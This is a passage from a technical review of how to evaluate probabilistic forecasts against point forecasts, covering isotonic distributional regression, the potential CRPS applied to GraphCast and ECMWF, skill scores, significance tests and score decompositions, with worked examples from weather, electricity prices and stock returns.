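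For rain, however, the fixed Gaussian scores worse than the bare forecast because it applies the same wide spread to dry and wet days and gives a large probability to negative rainfall. Moving that probability to zero rainfall improves the one-day score from 1.244 to 1.013, which is still much worse than IDR's 0.732. IDR's distribution can be narrow when the forecast is dry and wide when it is wet, and it gives no probability to negative rainfall because it uses only amounts that have occurred. An evaluator who used a fixed Gaussian would therefore wrongly conclude that turning a rain forecast into a distribution makes it worse.

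### Tests on electricity prices

Conversion is harder for electricity prices because the size of the errors can change greatly within months. Lipiecki and colleagues tested conversions on hourly prices in Germany and Spain from June 2019 to the end of 2023, which included the pandemic and the energy crisis. Their point forecasts came from a regression with about 250 inputs, and they refitted every conversion daily on the most recent 28 to 182 days. The scores below are for Germany, in euros per megawatt-hour, and are twice the published ones because Lipiecki and colleagues left the factor of two out of the CRPS.

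| Method | June 2019 to 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with past error variance | 2.82 | 8.74 | 21.76 | 9.28 |
| Conformal prediction | 2.74 | 8.80 | 21.73 | 9.16 |
| Quantile regression on the average forecast | 2.70 | 8.38 | 21.30 | 8.84 |
| IDR | 2.84 | 8.78 | 21.85 | 8.67 |
| Average of conformal, quantile regression and IDR | 2.62 | 7.94 | 20.40 | 8.43 |

IDR was the worst individual method in two of the four periods and the best in 2023. Windows of 28 to 182 cases are small for a method that must learn the shape of every distribution from the data. Quantile regression, which fits only two parameters per quantile level, was more dependable. Averaging the three distributions gave a score 6% to 9% below the Gaussian's in every period in both countries. IDR contributed most to the combination even though it was often weak alone, presumably because its distributions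 differed most from the others. Over the full test period, the average also beat a neural network that learns the distribution directly.

Lipiecki and Uniejewski followed this up with German prices from 2020 to 2024, using 25 small neural networks as point forecasters and a longer window of 364 days. They also introduced an isotonic version of quantile regression averaging, which does not allow negative weights, so raising a point forecast can never lower a predicted quantile. The scores are again twice the published ones.

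| Method | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors added to the forecast | 3.08 | 9.08 | 22.54 | 11.46 | 15.52 |
| Conformal prediction | 3.09 | 9.06 | 22.63 | 11.39 | 15.55 |
| IDR | 3.16 | 9.36 | 22.86 | 10.05 | 15.56 |
| Quantile regression on the average forecast | 3.10 | 8.68 | 22.03 | 10.53 | 15.21 |
| Quantile regression on all 25 forecasts | 3.27 | 9.41 | 23.53 | 10.79 | 15.56 |
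| Isotonic quantile regression on all 25 | 3.04 | 8.45 | 22.03 | 10.27 | 14.96 |

More flexibility did not always help. Ordinary quantile regression on all 25 forecasts had the worst (highest) CRPS in four of the five years, because it had to estimate 26 numbers per quantile from only 364 cases. Requiring the weights to be non-negative set most of them to zero and made the method one of the best. A version that penalized large weights, the lasso, scored almost the same but took about 30 times as long to compute.

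IDR again did best in 2023 and poorly in most other years. It did especially badly in the tails, where its average pinball loss for 98% intervals was 1.18, compared with 0.78 for isotonic quantile regression. This fits a warning by Walz and colleagues that IDR's distributions can be too narrow when the forecast is unusually high or low, because there are few similar past cases.

In the follow-up study, the best method in each year scored between 4% and 12% below the worst. This difference is much smaller than the roughly 25% gain from even a fixed Gaussian for temperature, but it is enough to change a close ranking. Evaluators who convert a point forecast should therefore report their method and, ideally, try a second one.

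### The potential CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues use IDR to compare single-valued forecasts with one another. AI weather models are trained to minimise an error measure, often squared error, while physics-based models are not designed to minimise any particular one. Ranking both by RMSE may therefore favour the AI models. The team instead fits IDR to each model's forecasts on the evaluation data and takes the mean CRPS of the fitted distributions, which they call the *potential CRPS*. It is 0.125 in the four-case example.

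Because IDR uses only the order of the forecasts, the potential CRPS stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of them. A model that is always 10 °C too warm gets the same score as it would without the bias. The score therefore measures the information in the forecasts, and a user who takes them at face value may have much larger errors. The potential CRPS is zero only if the outcome never falls when the forecast rises and equal forecasts always have equal outcomes. Its upper limit is the no-information score, which is 0.625 in the four-case example.

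Gneiting and colleagues illustrated the invariance with a simulation. They drew 10,000 values of a "weather state" between 0 and 10 and, for each, an outcome from a skewed gamma distribution that depends on the state. Four imaginary models receive the exact state but output different numbers. One outputs the state itself, and the others output the mean, the median or the 90% quantile of the outcome.

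| Number reported | RMSE | MAE | Pinball loss at 90% | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather state | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each of the three error measures ranks a different model first, although all four models contain the same information and have the same potential CRPS, 3.52. The median forecast is already the correct median, so the drop from its MAE of 5.00 to a potential CRPS of 3.52 comes almost entirely from adding a distribution. This 30% reduction is very close to the 29.3% for a Gaussian. The correct gamma distributions also have an expected CRPS of about 3.52, which suggests that fitting IDR to the outcomes being scored gives little advantage with 10,000 cases.

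With fewer cases the advantage is larger. If a forecast has no relation to the outcome and the n cases are independent, the fit lowers the expected score below that of the true outcome distribution by the fraction

(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n) / n.

This is 52% for 4 cases, 13% for 30, 5% for 100 and 1% for 730. It is usually larger for informative forecasts, because IDR then fits more separate steps, and for weather on consecutive days, because those cases are not independent. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the measure for samples of a few hundred to a few thousand cases. Larger samples are slow to compute unless the evaluator splits the data into subsets.

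An evaluator can avoid this advantage by fitting IDR on data other than the data being scored. Walz and colleagues fitted it on earlier years. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), a study of rainfall in Africa, combines IDR with blocked cross-validation, which divides the data into blocks and scores each block using a fit to the others. Using separate data matters most when a converted point forecast is compared with a forecast issued as a distribution, because only the converted forecast would benefit from being fitted to the outcomes. When several converted forecasts are compared with each other, they all have roughly the same advantage.

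### GraphCast and the ECMWF model

Gneiting and colleagues applied the potential CRPS to WeatherBench 2, a public collection of forecasts for 2020. They compared ECMWF's high-resolution model with two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. The forecasts were for air pressure, temperature and wind near the surface, one to ten days ahead, with about 730 cases at each point of a global grid.

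When all three models started from the same estimate of the current weather, GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for every variable and lead time, so its lead does not depend on using a measure that resembles its training objective. Pangu-Weather generally beat the ECMWF model for pressure and wind but lost to it for temperature. The temperature results are less clear when the models start from different estimates, because the ranking then depends on which estimate the evaluator treats as the truth.

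The ranking also seems to hold for extremes. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives weight only to values beyond a high or low threshold. The order of the models stayed largely the same, even for record-breaking values, with GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, ahead in most settings. If the threshold is the same in every case, the ordinary IDR fit also minimises the weighted score and can be reused. If the threshold varies, the team first expresses forecasts and outcomes relative to it. This can change the order of the forecasts, so IDR has to be fitted again.

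### A converted single forecast against a full ensemble

ECMWF's ensemble takes 10 to 15 times as much computing power as its single high-resolution run, yet Gneiting and colleagues found that the converted single run has a similar CRPS for pressure, temperature and wind. The two scores had a correlation near 1 across grid points. The converted run scored slightly too well at one day ahead and worse than the ensemble at seven and ten days.

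The conversion benefits from hindsight, but the ensemble contains information about how predictable each day's weather is. Gneiting and colleagues suggest that this information matters more at longer lead times, which would explain why the ensemble performs better there.

Walz and colleagues fitted the conversion to earlier years, so their temperature results don't rely on hindsight. The ensemble's CRPS was 5% lower than the IDR forecast's at three days and 11% lower at five. Converting the single forecast still closed 87% of the gap between the unconverted forecast's score and the ensemble's at three days, and 77% at five. Anyone with a record of past errors could therefore have gained most of the ensemble's apparent advantage by converting the single forecast.

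This comparison understates the ensemble's value. Walz and colleagues used its raw output, but meteorologists usually correct ensembles for bias and for a spread that is too narrow, which would improve its score. The lack of correction also helps explain why IDR beat the ensemble for rain one day ahead at Frankfurt, where the ensemble's grid-box values were compared with measurements from a single weather station. The comparison also covers only one quantity at one place and time. Each ensemble member is a complete weather scenario, so a power grid operator can use the ensemble to estimate the risk of low wind across a whole region, which distributions fitted separately at each location do not provide.

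### Ensembles from forecasts issued at different times

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, build a distribution without using past errors. They treat forecasts that the same model issued at different times for the same moment as members of a *lagged ensemble*. Each ensemble has nine members, with starting times 12 hours apart, from 48 hours before the nominal starting time to 48 hours after it. A "five-day" forecast therefore combines forecasts made between three and seven days ahead.

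GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had lower RMSE than the ECMWF model on single forecasts for 2018, and GraphCast's lead grew with time. But the CRPS of the lagged ensembles was almost the same for all three models. Brenowitz and colleagues attribute this to GraphCast's training, which penalises squared errors up to three days ahead. Such training pushes forecasts towards the average of possible outcomes and removes variation that the model cannot predict. This lowers the error of each forecast but makes the members of a lagged ensemble too similar. In experiments with another AI model, training over longer periods sharply reduced the RMSE of single forecasts but improved the CRPS much less, because the spread shrank.

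The main criticism is that lagged ensembles overstate the model's skill. Four of the nine members start after the forecast they are supposed to represent, so they use weather observations that a real forecaster would not have had. Brenowitz and colleagues acknowledge this "artificial advantage", which makes the lagged ECMWF ensemble score better than the operational one. Gneiting and colleagues consider the resulting estimate far too optimistic and point out that their own measure uses only forecasts at the lead time being evaluated. Leaving out the later starts would remove the advantage, but most of the remaining members would have started before the forecast being evaluated.

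The advantage matters less when ranking models, because they all receive the same extra information, but it is a serious problem when a converted point forecast is compared with a real probabilistic one. IDR can also have an unfair advantage in that comparison, but the evaluator can remove it by fitting IDR to other data.

The two approaches also treat a forecast with too little variation differently. IDR takes the spread from the outcomes, so a model that always predicts close to the average is not penalised if its forecasts are in the right order. A lagged ensemble takes the spread from the model, so a model that varies too little is penalised. This probably explains much of why GraphCast leads on the potential CRPS but only ties in the lagged comparison, although the two studies also used different years and mostly different variables. The lagged version is more useful for choosing a model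 to run as an ensemble. A conversion based on past errors is more suitable for comparing a published number with a published distribution, because it estimates what a user could have worked out from the number and its track record.

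## How should the gain be measured, divided into parts and tested?

An evaluator can identify the sources of a probabilistic forecast's advantage by converting the rival point forecast into a distribution and then computing four scores on the same cases.

| Score | Forecast | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | The rival's point forecast | MAE |
| B | The median of the predictive distribution | MAE |
| C | The rival's point forecast, converted with past errors only | Mean CRPS |
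| D | The full predictive distribution | Mean CRPS |

Comparing A with B shows which central forecast is better. Anyone with a record of the rival's errors could achieve the fall from A to C. The difference between C and D shows what the distributional method adds beyond that record, and it can be negative.

All four averages must cover the same places, dates and lead times, and use the same unit. The conversion may use only errors that were known when the forecaster issued the forecast. For a forecast issued on the 10th of the month for the 15th, the latest usable error comes from the forecast issued on the 5th, because the outcomes of later forecasts are still unknown.

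### Why A and D are not enough

A table that reports MAE and CRPS together contains only A and D. A keeps the same value across the four situations below, and so does D, so the headline gain is 29.3% in each. All errors are Gaussian, and the scores are in °C.

| Situation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same centre, some days harder to forecast than others | 1.596 | 1.596 | 1.195 | 1.128 |
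| Same centre, all days equally hard | 1.596 | 1.596 | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| Distribution has the better centre but is far too narrow | 1.596 | 1.436 | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| Rival knows more but is always 1.26 °C too warm | 1.596 | 1.596 | 0.846 | 1.128 |

If all days are equally hard to forecast, the distribution adds no information beyond the rival point forecast's record of past errors. If the rival is more informative but has a constant bias, using that record to convert it into a distribution removes the bias as well as adding a spread. The original distribution then scores 33% worse than the converted rival. A user who has the rival's past errors should therefore choose the rival, although the joint table ranks the distribution first.

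With the narrow distribution, C again equals D, but this time because the forecaster's overconfidence cancels the benefit of a more accurate median. The median's errors have a standard deviation of 1.8 °C, compared with the rival's 2 °C, but the forecaster states a standard deviation of only 0.77 °C. When A and B differ like this, the evaluator should also convert the median into a distribution using its past errors. Here that gives a score of 1.016, so users would do better to use the spread of the past errors than the stated spread.

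Laio and Tamea's table for the Tanaro flood contains A, B and D but not C, so it does not show how much a record of past errors would have improved the single-number forecast.

### An example with two kinds of day

In the first situation, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C on half the days and 3 °C on the other half. Both forecasters give the correct centre every day, but only the distribution shows which standard deviation applies that day.

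The average standard deviation is 2 °C, so A and B are each 0.798 × 2 = 1.596 °C, and D is 0.564 × 2 = 1.128 °C.

To calculate C, suppose the evaluator adds a long record of past errors to the point forecast. The record mixes both kinds of day, so the converted forecast has the same shape every day. Its expected CRPS is half the average distance between two errors drawn independently from the record. The difference between two such errors is Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

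| Days the two errors come from | Probability | Variance of the difference | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 0.25 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.128 |
| One easy, one hard | 0.50 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 2.523 |
| Both hard | 0.25 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 3.385 |

The weighted average of these distances is 2.390, and half of it gives C = 1.195.

The score falls by 0.401 from A to C, or 25.1% of A, and this gain comes from a constant error distribution. It falls by another 0.067 from C to D, or 4.2% of A, and this smaller gain comes from knowing which days are uncertain. Together they make up the headline gain of 29.3%. Relative to C, the distributional method improves the score by 5.6%.

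The split depends on how much the difficulty varies from day to day:

| Standard deviation on the two kinds of day | A to C, as a share of A | C to D, as a share of A | C to D, as a share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 29.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 and 2 | 27.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 and 3 | 25.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 and 9 | 19.4% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| 0 and any other value | 14.6% | 14.6% | 17.2% |

Even if half the days are perfectly predictable, knowing which ones accounts for only half of the gain. This knowledge can help a particular user more than the CRPS indicates. For the shop in the earlier example, whose two standard deviations were also in the ratio 1 to 3, the daily distribution cut costs by 17% compared with a fixed margin. The CRPS gives a smaller figure because it also includes users whose best order is near the median, who hardly need to know the spread.

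C also depends on the length of the record of past errors. With only 30 independent errors, its expected value rises from 1.195 to 1.235, and the distribution's advantage over it grows from 5.6% to 8.6%. Users with an equally short record would gain that much, but those with a longer one would gain less.

### What a skill score can mean

The percentages above are skill scores, or relative improvements on a reference forecast, so the same forecast can have very different skill depending on the reference. Suppose the correct centre varies with a standard deviation of 4 °C, independently of how hard the day is to forecast. The full distribution in the two-kinds-of-day example then has these skill scores:

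| Reference | Score of the reference | Skill of the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the historical record | 3.640 | 0.69 |
| Historical record as a distribution | 2.580 | 0.56 |
| Rival's point forecast (A) | 1.596 | 0.29 |
| Rival's converted forecast (C) | 1.195 | 0.06 |

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, accepts that a skill score can be easy to interpret when it compares point forecasts by MAE. If a forecaster has an MAE of 3 and the reference has 4, the skill is 0.25, and the forecaster's predictions are on average 25% closer to the outcomes than the reference's. He has three objections to skill scores for probabilistic forecasts.

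The first objection is that a skill of 1 requires knowing the outcome in advance. In the example, the best possible forecast from the same information has a skill of only 0.29 relative to A. Wheatcroft describes an alternative that divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible for a probabilistic forecast. By that measure, the rival's converted forecast achieves 86% of the possible improvement on A. The alternative is rarely usable because nobody knows the best possible score outside invented examples.

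Skill scores are also biased in small samples, because they divide by an average that is uncertain. Wheatcroft takes two equally good point forecasters with independent Gaussian errors and compares their mean squared errors over N cases. The expected skill of either one relative to the other should be zero but is −2/(N − 2), so each appears worse on average when the other is the reference. The bias is −0.25 for 10 cases and −0.02 for 100.

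Finally, Wheatcroft argues that the ratio obscures what the original score measures. He discusses the Brier and logarithmic scores, and the argument seems weaker for the CRPS, because a CRPS 29% lower than a rival's MAE means a 29% lower average cost for users who take each forecast at face value and whose cost ratios are evenly spread. But skill scores based on different measures still cannot be compared, because halving every error gives a skill of 0.5 by absolute error and 0.75 by squared error.

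Wheatcroft recommends reporting differences between raw scores. Differences alone are not enough to compare results in degrees with results in millimetres, so it is best to publish the four raw scores and let readers calculate the ratios.

### Places and seasons with different climates

A reference that pools different climates can make a forecast with no skill appear skilful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather. The best available forecast for each island is its own historical distribution, which should have zero skill. But if the evaluator combines both islands' records into one reference, three common skill measures become positive, and they increase with the difference between the islands' average temperatures.

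The same happens with the CRPS. Suppose temperatures average 15 °C on one island and 25 °C on the other, with a standard deviation of 3 °C on both. Forecasting from each island's own record gives an expected CRPS of 1.69 °C, and forecasting from the pooled record gives 3.35 °C. Measured against the pooled record, a forecast that does no better than the local records appears to have a skill of 0.50, and one that improves on them by 30% appears to have a skill of 0.65. Pooling therefore also halves the difference in skill between the two forecasts, from 0.30 to 0.15.

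Seasons cause the same problem. Gneiting and colleagues note that a historical record for the whole year is a weak reference, and their converted forecasts can never have negative skill relative to it. When they compared GraphCast with a climatology that changes with the season, GraphCast's skill for temperature and wind disappeared at lead times of seven to ten days.

Even with a suitable reference for each place, the evaluator has to choose whether to average the skills or the scores. Suppose the reference scores 1 in a calm place and 3 in a changeable one, while the forecast scores 1 and 1.5. The skills are 0 in the calm place and 0.5 in the changeable one, which average 0.25. Averaging the scores first gives a skill of 1 − 1.25/2, or 0.375, which is higher because the changeable place contributes more to both averages.

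Hamill and Juras used 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States to measure how much this can matter. They scored the forecasts with the equitable threat score, which is 0 for random yes/no forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. For rain above 5 mm in a day, pooling all places gave a score of about 0.415. Dividing the places into six groups by climate, scoring each group and averaging the scores gave about 0.28.

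They prefer to average the skill of separate groups, but acknowledge that outliers can distort the result. If the reference scores 0.05 at a very dry station and the forecast scores 0.10, the skill there is −1, even though the scores differ by only 0.05. Gneiting and colleagues average the scores before taking the ratio, which avoids this problem but gives more weight to places with more variable weather. The choice depends on whether the evaluator cares about the total error or wants every place to count equally.

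Averaging the gain over single days never makes sense, because the ratio is undefined when the point forecast is exactly right and its error is zero. Hamill and Juras also suggest running the historical forecasts through the same calculation to check that they have zero skill.

### Testing the difference

An average advantage could be due to chance, so the evaluator needs a significance test. The test should use *paired differences*, meaning one forecast's score minus the other's in each case. A hard case usually raises both scores, and the subtraction removes most of that shared variation.

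In the two-kinds-of-day example, the daily difference between the converted forecast and the full distribution averages 0.067, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. If the days are independent, about 73 of them give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An evaluator who compared the two averages as if they came from separate samples, instead of pairing the forecasts by day, would need about 4,500 days for each forecast.

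The *Diebold–Mariano test*, which is common in economics, divides the mean difference by its estimated standard error:

z = mean difference / √(V/n)

Here n is the number of cases. If the cases are independent, V is the variance of the differences, and in a large sample a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Forecasts for several days ahead are usually not independent. Five-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday cover mostly the same weather, so one unexpected storm can spoil both. For forecasts issued daily for h days ahead, the standard version of the test therefore uses

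V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁),

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart.

This estimate can be negative, and the test then cannot be calculated. For example, suppose eight differences between two-day forecasts alternate between 3 and 1. Their variance is 1 and the estimated covariance between neighbours is −0.875, so V is 1 − 2 × 0.875 = −0.75. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that negative estimates are frequent at sample sizes that occur in practice. They examine remedies, including estimates of V that are always positive.

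A *block bootstrap* avoids the formula. The evaluator cuts the series of differences into blocks of consecutive days, draws blocks at random with replacement until they form a new series as long as the original, and records the new series' mean. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the mean could vary by chance. The blocks must be long enough to keep dependent days together. To get an interval for a percentage gain, the evaluator draws the same blocks for both forecasts and recalculates the ratio each time.

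Gneiting and colleagues use a block permutation test, which simulates what would happen if two models were equally good. Their forecasts start twice a day, so at k days ahead they group the score differences between the models into blocks of 2k. They give each block a random plus or minus sign, repeat this 1,000 times and check where the real difference ranks among the results. The year's 732 forecasts make only about 37 blocks at ten days ahead. When the weather models started from different estimates of current conditions, many of the differences in temperature scores between the AI models and the ECMWF model were not significant.

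The test was run at 29,040 grid points. If two models were equally good everywhere, about 1,450 of them would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. A map of significant points therefore needs a stricter threshold.

The evaluator should test A against B and C against D. Testing A against D is almost useless, because a distribution with a reasonable spread has a lower expected score than its own median. With enough cases, the difference will be significant even between two forecasters who have the same information.

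### Honest spreads or better information?

Two distributions can have the same CRPS for different reasons. One forecaster may know little but state the uncertainty correctly, while another knows more but is overconfident. Unger's formula, described earlier, splits the score of a single day. To separate honesty from information, the evaluator needs to split the mean over many days:

mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

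*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024) explains how to find the three terms by scoring three sets of forecasts. The first set is the original forecasts. The second is the same forecasts, recalibrated so that their probabilities match the outcomes. The third uses the distribution of all outcomes as the forecast for every case.

- *Miscalibration* is how much recalibration improves the score. Lower is better.
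- *Discrimination* is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the distribution of all outcomes. Higher is better, because it shows that the forecasts can tell different situations apart.
- *Uncertainty* is the score of the distribution of all outcomes. It is the same for every forecaster.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the same three terms for proper scoring rules in general and notes that some authors call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution".

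For the two-kinds-of-day example, with the same variation in the centre as before, the expected values are:

| Forecast | Mean CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast (A) | 1.596 | 0.401 | 1.385 | 2.580 |
| Converted point forecast (C) | 1.195 | 0 | 1.385 | 2.580 |
| Full distribution (D) | 1.128 | 0 | 1.451 | 2.580 |
| Full distribution with every spread halved | 1.220 | 0.092 | 1.451 | 2.580 |

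The fall from A to C comes entirely from lower miscalibration. The converted forecast separates situations no more finely than the point forecast does, but its probabilities reflect the errors it makes. The fall from C to D comes entirely from better discrimination, because the spread of the full distribution varies with how hard each day is to forecast.

The distribution with halved spreads has a worse CRPS than the converted point forecast, so comparing C and D would favour the point forecast. The decomposition shows that the distribution still contains more information. Doubling its spreads would lower its CRPS to 1.128.

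The potential CRPS from the previous section is uncertainty minus discrimination. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, the uncertainty was about 5.2, and the median and the 90% quantile both had a potential CRPS of 3.52, so both had a discrimination of about 1.7. Their miscalibration, which is the MAE minus the potential CRPS, was 1.48 for the median and 6.27 for the 90% quantile.

### How to recalibrate a distribution

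The decomposition is reliable only if the recalibration is. The most direct method groups identical forecasts and replaces each one with the distribution of the outcomes in its group. In practice almost every forecast is different, so a group usually contains one case, and the recalibrated forecast puts all its probability on the outcome that occurred. Its CRPS is zero, so the method attributes the original forecast's entire CRPS to miscalibration.

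Arnold and colleagues instead use isotonic distributional regression, with the original distributions as its input. They assume that if one forecast has higher values than another at every quantile, it should not have lower values after both are recalibrated. This guarantees that none of the three terms is negative. Hersbach's older, popular method can produce negative discrimination, which is hard to interpret.

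The estimate of miscalibration depends heavily on the method. For ECMWF's one-day ensemble forecasts of rain at Frankfurt, the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm. A slightly modified version of Hersbach's method gave a miscalibration of 0.08 mm, while the isotonic method gave 0.34 mm. Two other methods, which recalibrate each threshold or each quantile separately, gave 0.16 and 0.18 mm. A paper should therefore name its method and use it for every forecaster.

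The isotonic method also has trouble with Gaussian forecasts that have different spreads. For example, a forecast centred on 21 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C has a higher median than one centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, but it also gives more probability to temperatures below 19 °C (25%, compared with 16%), so neither is higher at every quantile. If few forecasts can be ordered, the recalibration follows individual outcomes too closely and exaggerates the miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing distributions only over a limited range that includes all the outcomes. For one method with varying Gaussian spreads, this raised the share of pairs that could be ordered from zero to about 90% or more.

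Like the potential CRPS, the decomposition is fitted to the outcomes being scored, so in a finite sample even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually have an estimated miscalibration above zero. The four-score procedure avoids this because C uses only past errors, so the two analyses are best used together.

Arnold and colleagues applied their method to rain forecasts for Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. ECMWF's raw ensemble had very good discrimination but poor calibration, and statistical correction improved its CRPS considerably. Correction methods that assume a fixed distribution shape had better discrimination but worse calibration than more flexible ones. Scores worsened at longer lead times because discrimination fell.

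*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) extends such decompositions to scores that emphasise extreme outcomes. The miscalibration term then measures calibration in the relevant tail, where a forecaster may be much less reliable than on ordinary days.

Arnold and colleagues tested seven ways of adding uncertainty to a neural network's predictions on eight machine-learning datasets. *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, had high discrimination but poor calibration. Putting the same Gaussian spread around every prediction, which is one way to obtain score C, did surprisingly well. It usually had low discrimination compared with the other methods, but also low miscalibration.

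## How large are the gains in published comparisons?

Published gains from probabilistic forecasting range from about 1% to more than 40%, largely because researchers use different baselines. Some compare their distribution with a rival's point forecast (A against D in the four-score procedure). Others convert the rival's forecast into a distribution first (C against D). A few publish the MAE of their own distribution's median next to its CRPS, which lets readers compare B with D.

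### Against a bare point forecast

*Bayesian inference of quasi-linear radial diffusion parameters using Van Allen Probes* (Sarma, Chandorkar and colleagues, 2020) models the density of high-energy electrons in the Earth's radiation belts with a diffusion equation that has seven uncertain parameters. Sarma and colleagues used 30 days of satellite measurements to estimate a probability distribution for the parameters, then solved the equation for many sets of values drawn from it. These solutions form the predictive distribution. Over a year that included the 30 days used for fitting, its mean CRPS was 0.429, compared with 0.499 for the deterministic version, a gain of 14%.

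The deterministic score is the absolute error of a single run with parameter values from earlier literature. The probabilistic version therefore differs in its newly fitted parameters as well as its spread.

A gain below 29%, such as this one, is not evidence of a better central forecast. If the distribution were Gaussian with the correct spread, its median would have an MAE of 0.429/0.707, or 0.607, 22% worse than the deterministic run's. If the spread contributed nothing, the median's MAE would be 0.429, 14% better than the deterministic run's.

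Another result from Sarma and colleagues suggests that the centre of the forecast did improve. They ran the equation once with the most probable parameter values and got an average relative error of 0.067, compared with 0.074 for the literature values. If the absolute error fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.45, and the spread would account for only the last 5% of improvement. This is a rough estimate, because relative and absolute errors weight locations differently. But 5% is a small gain for a calibrated distribution, so the ensemble was probably too narrow. Its spread reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not errors in the equation, which omits the local acceleration of electrons.

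In Laio and Tamea's flood forecasts, the distribution's gain over the best single number was 24% one hour ahead and 43% six hours ahead. At six hours, the distribution also had a much better median.

### Stock returns: a converted forecast against learned distributions

He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, asked what matters more for forecasting financial returns, the architecture of a neural network or the kind of output it produces. Their main data are 1,832 monthly returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1871 to 2023. They trained four architectures, each with three kinds of output:

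- a single number, to which they added Gaussian noise with the standard deviation of the errors on the training data
- a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation the network predicts for each case
- a mixture of four Gaussians, which can have fatter tails or several peaks

Adding noise to the single number turns a point forecast into a distribution, so the learned distributions gain no advantage merely from having a spread. He and Zhang tested forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead in five test periods of 128 months, retraining the networks for each period using only earlier data. With three random starting points for each combination, this took 720 training runs.

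The table shows the improvement in CRPS relative to the TimesNet architecture with a point output, averaged over the four horizons.

| Architecture | Point output with added noise | Learned Gaussian | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0 (reference) | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| DLinear | −0.2% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| N-BEATS | −0.1% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| iTransformer | −0.1% | −0.4% | 3.0% |
| Average | −0.1% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

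Replacing added noise with a learned Gaussian improves the CRPS by about 1.3%, and replacing the Gaussian with a mixture improves it by another 2.4%. Most of the first gain comes from N-BEATS, without which it would average only 0.4%.

The improvement probably comes from the shape and changing width of the distributions rather than from better central forecasts. He and Zhang applied a *model confidence set*, a procedure that removes models with significantly larger errors, to the squared errors of all 12 variants, and it removed none at the 5% level. This is weak evidence by itself, because monthly returns are so noisy that real differences are hard to detect. However, the mixtures' squared errors were also slightly larger on average than those of the point outputs.

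The added noise may also have been a weak baseline. About 96% of outcomes fell inside its 90% intervals, which suggests the noise was too wide. If the errors were Gaussian, that coverage would mean the standard deviation was 25% too large, which would worsen the CRPS by 1.4%. Fat tails explain part of the excess coverage, but noise estimated from more recent errors might have matched the learned Gaussian.

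### How solid are the stock-return results?

The mixture scored better than the point output for all 16 combinations of architecture and horizon, and each difference was significant at the 5% level. But each significance test used only five numbers, one per test period, and He and Zhang call the results suggestive.

The largest reported gain, an average of 6.4% for N-BEATS with a mixture one month ahead, is the least reliable. Its bootstrap interval runs from −2.3% to 3.9%, which includes zero but not the reported 6.4%. He and Zhang explain that the 6.4% averages the percentage gains of separate runs, while the bootstrap averages the scores first and then takes their ratio. The two methods can give different results when some periods are much harder to forecast than others, as with the calm and changeable places in the previous section. The bootstrap result is closer to what a user would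 experience over the whole period.

The mixture's advantage also varies by period, quantile and model. With TimesNet, the mixture scored 14% better than the learned Gaussian at 12 months during the 1970s, but 5% worse at one month during the 2008 financial crisis. Its pinball loss was 9% lower than that of added noise at the 5% quantile, but 7% higher at the 1% quantile. With two classical models, ARIMA and GARCH, instead of neural networks, adding simple noise to the one-month forecast gave a CRPS 3% to 5% better than using a mixture.

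They repeated the experiment on four daily series. The figures are again average improvements over TimesNet with a point output.

| Daily series | Point output with added noise | Learned Gaussian | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility | −0.1% | −24.4% | 3.8% |
| Ten-year US Treasury yield | −2.1% | −4.7% | −0.6% |
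| Euro–dollar returns | 0.0% | −7.0% | −0.1% |

For Treasury yields and the euro–dollar rate, none of the three outputs improved on the reference on average. The learned Gaussian was clearly worse than added noise for both. The mixture's result is less clear because the text does not match the averages in the table. According to the text, the mixture was 0.15% above the reference for the euro–dollar rate and worse than the point output at every horizon for Treasury yields. A difference of about 0.1% on the euro–dollar rate is best treated as zero.

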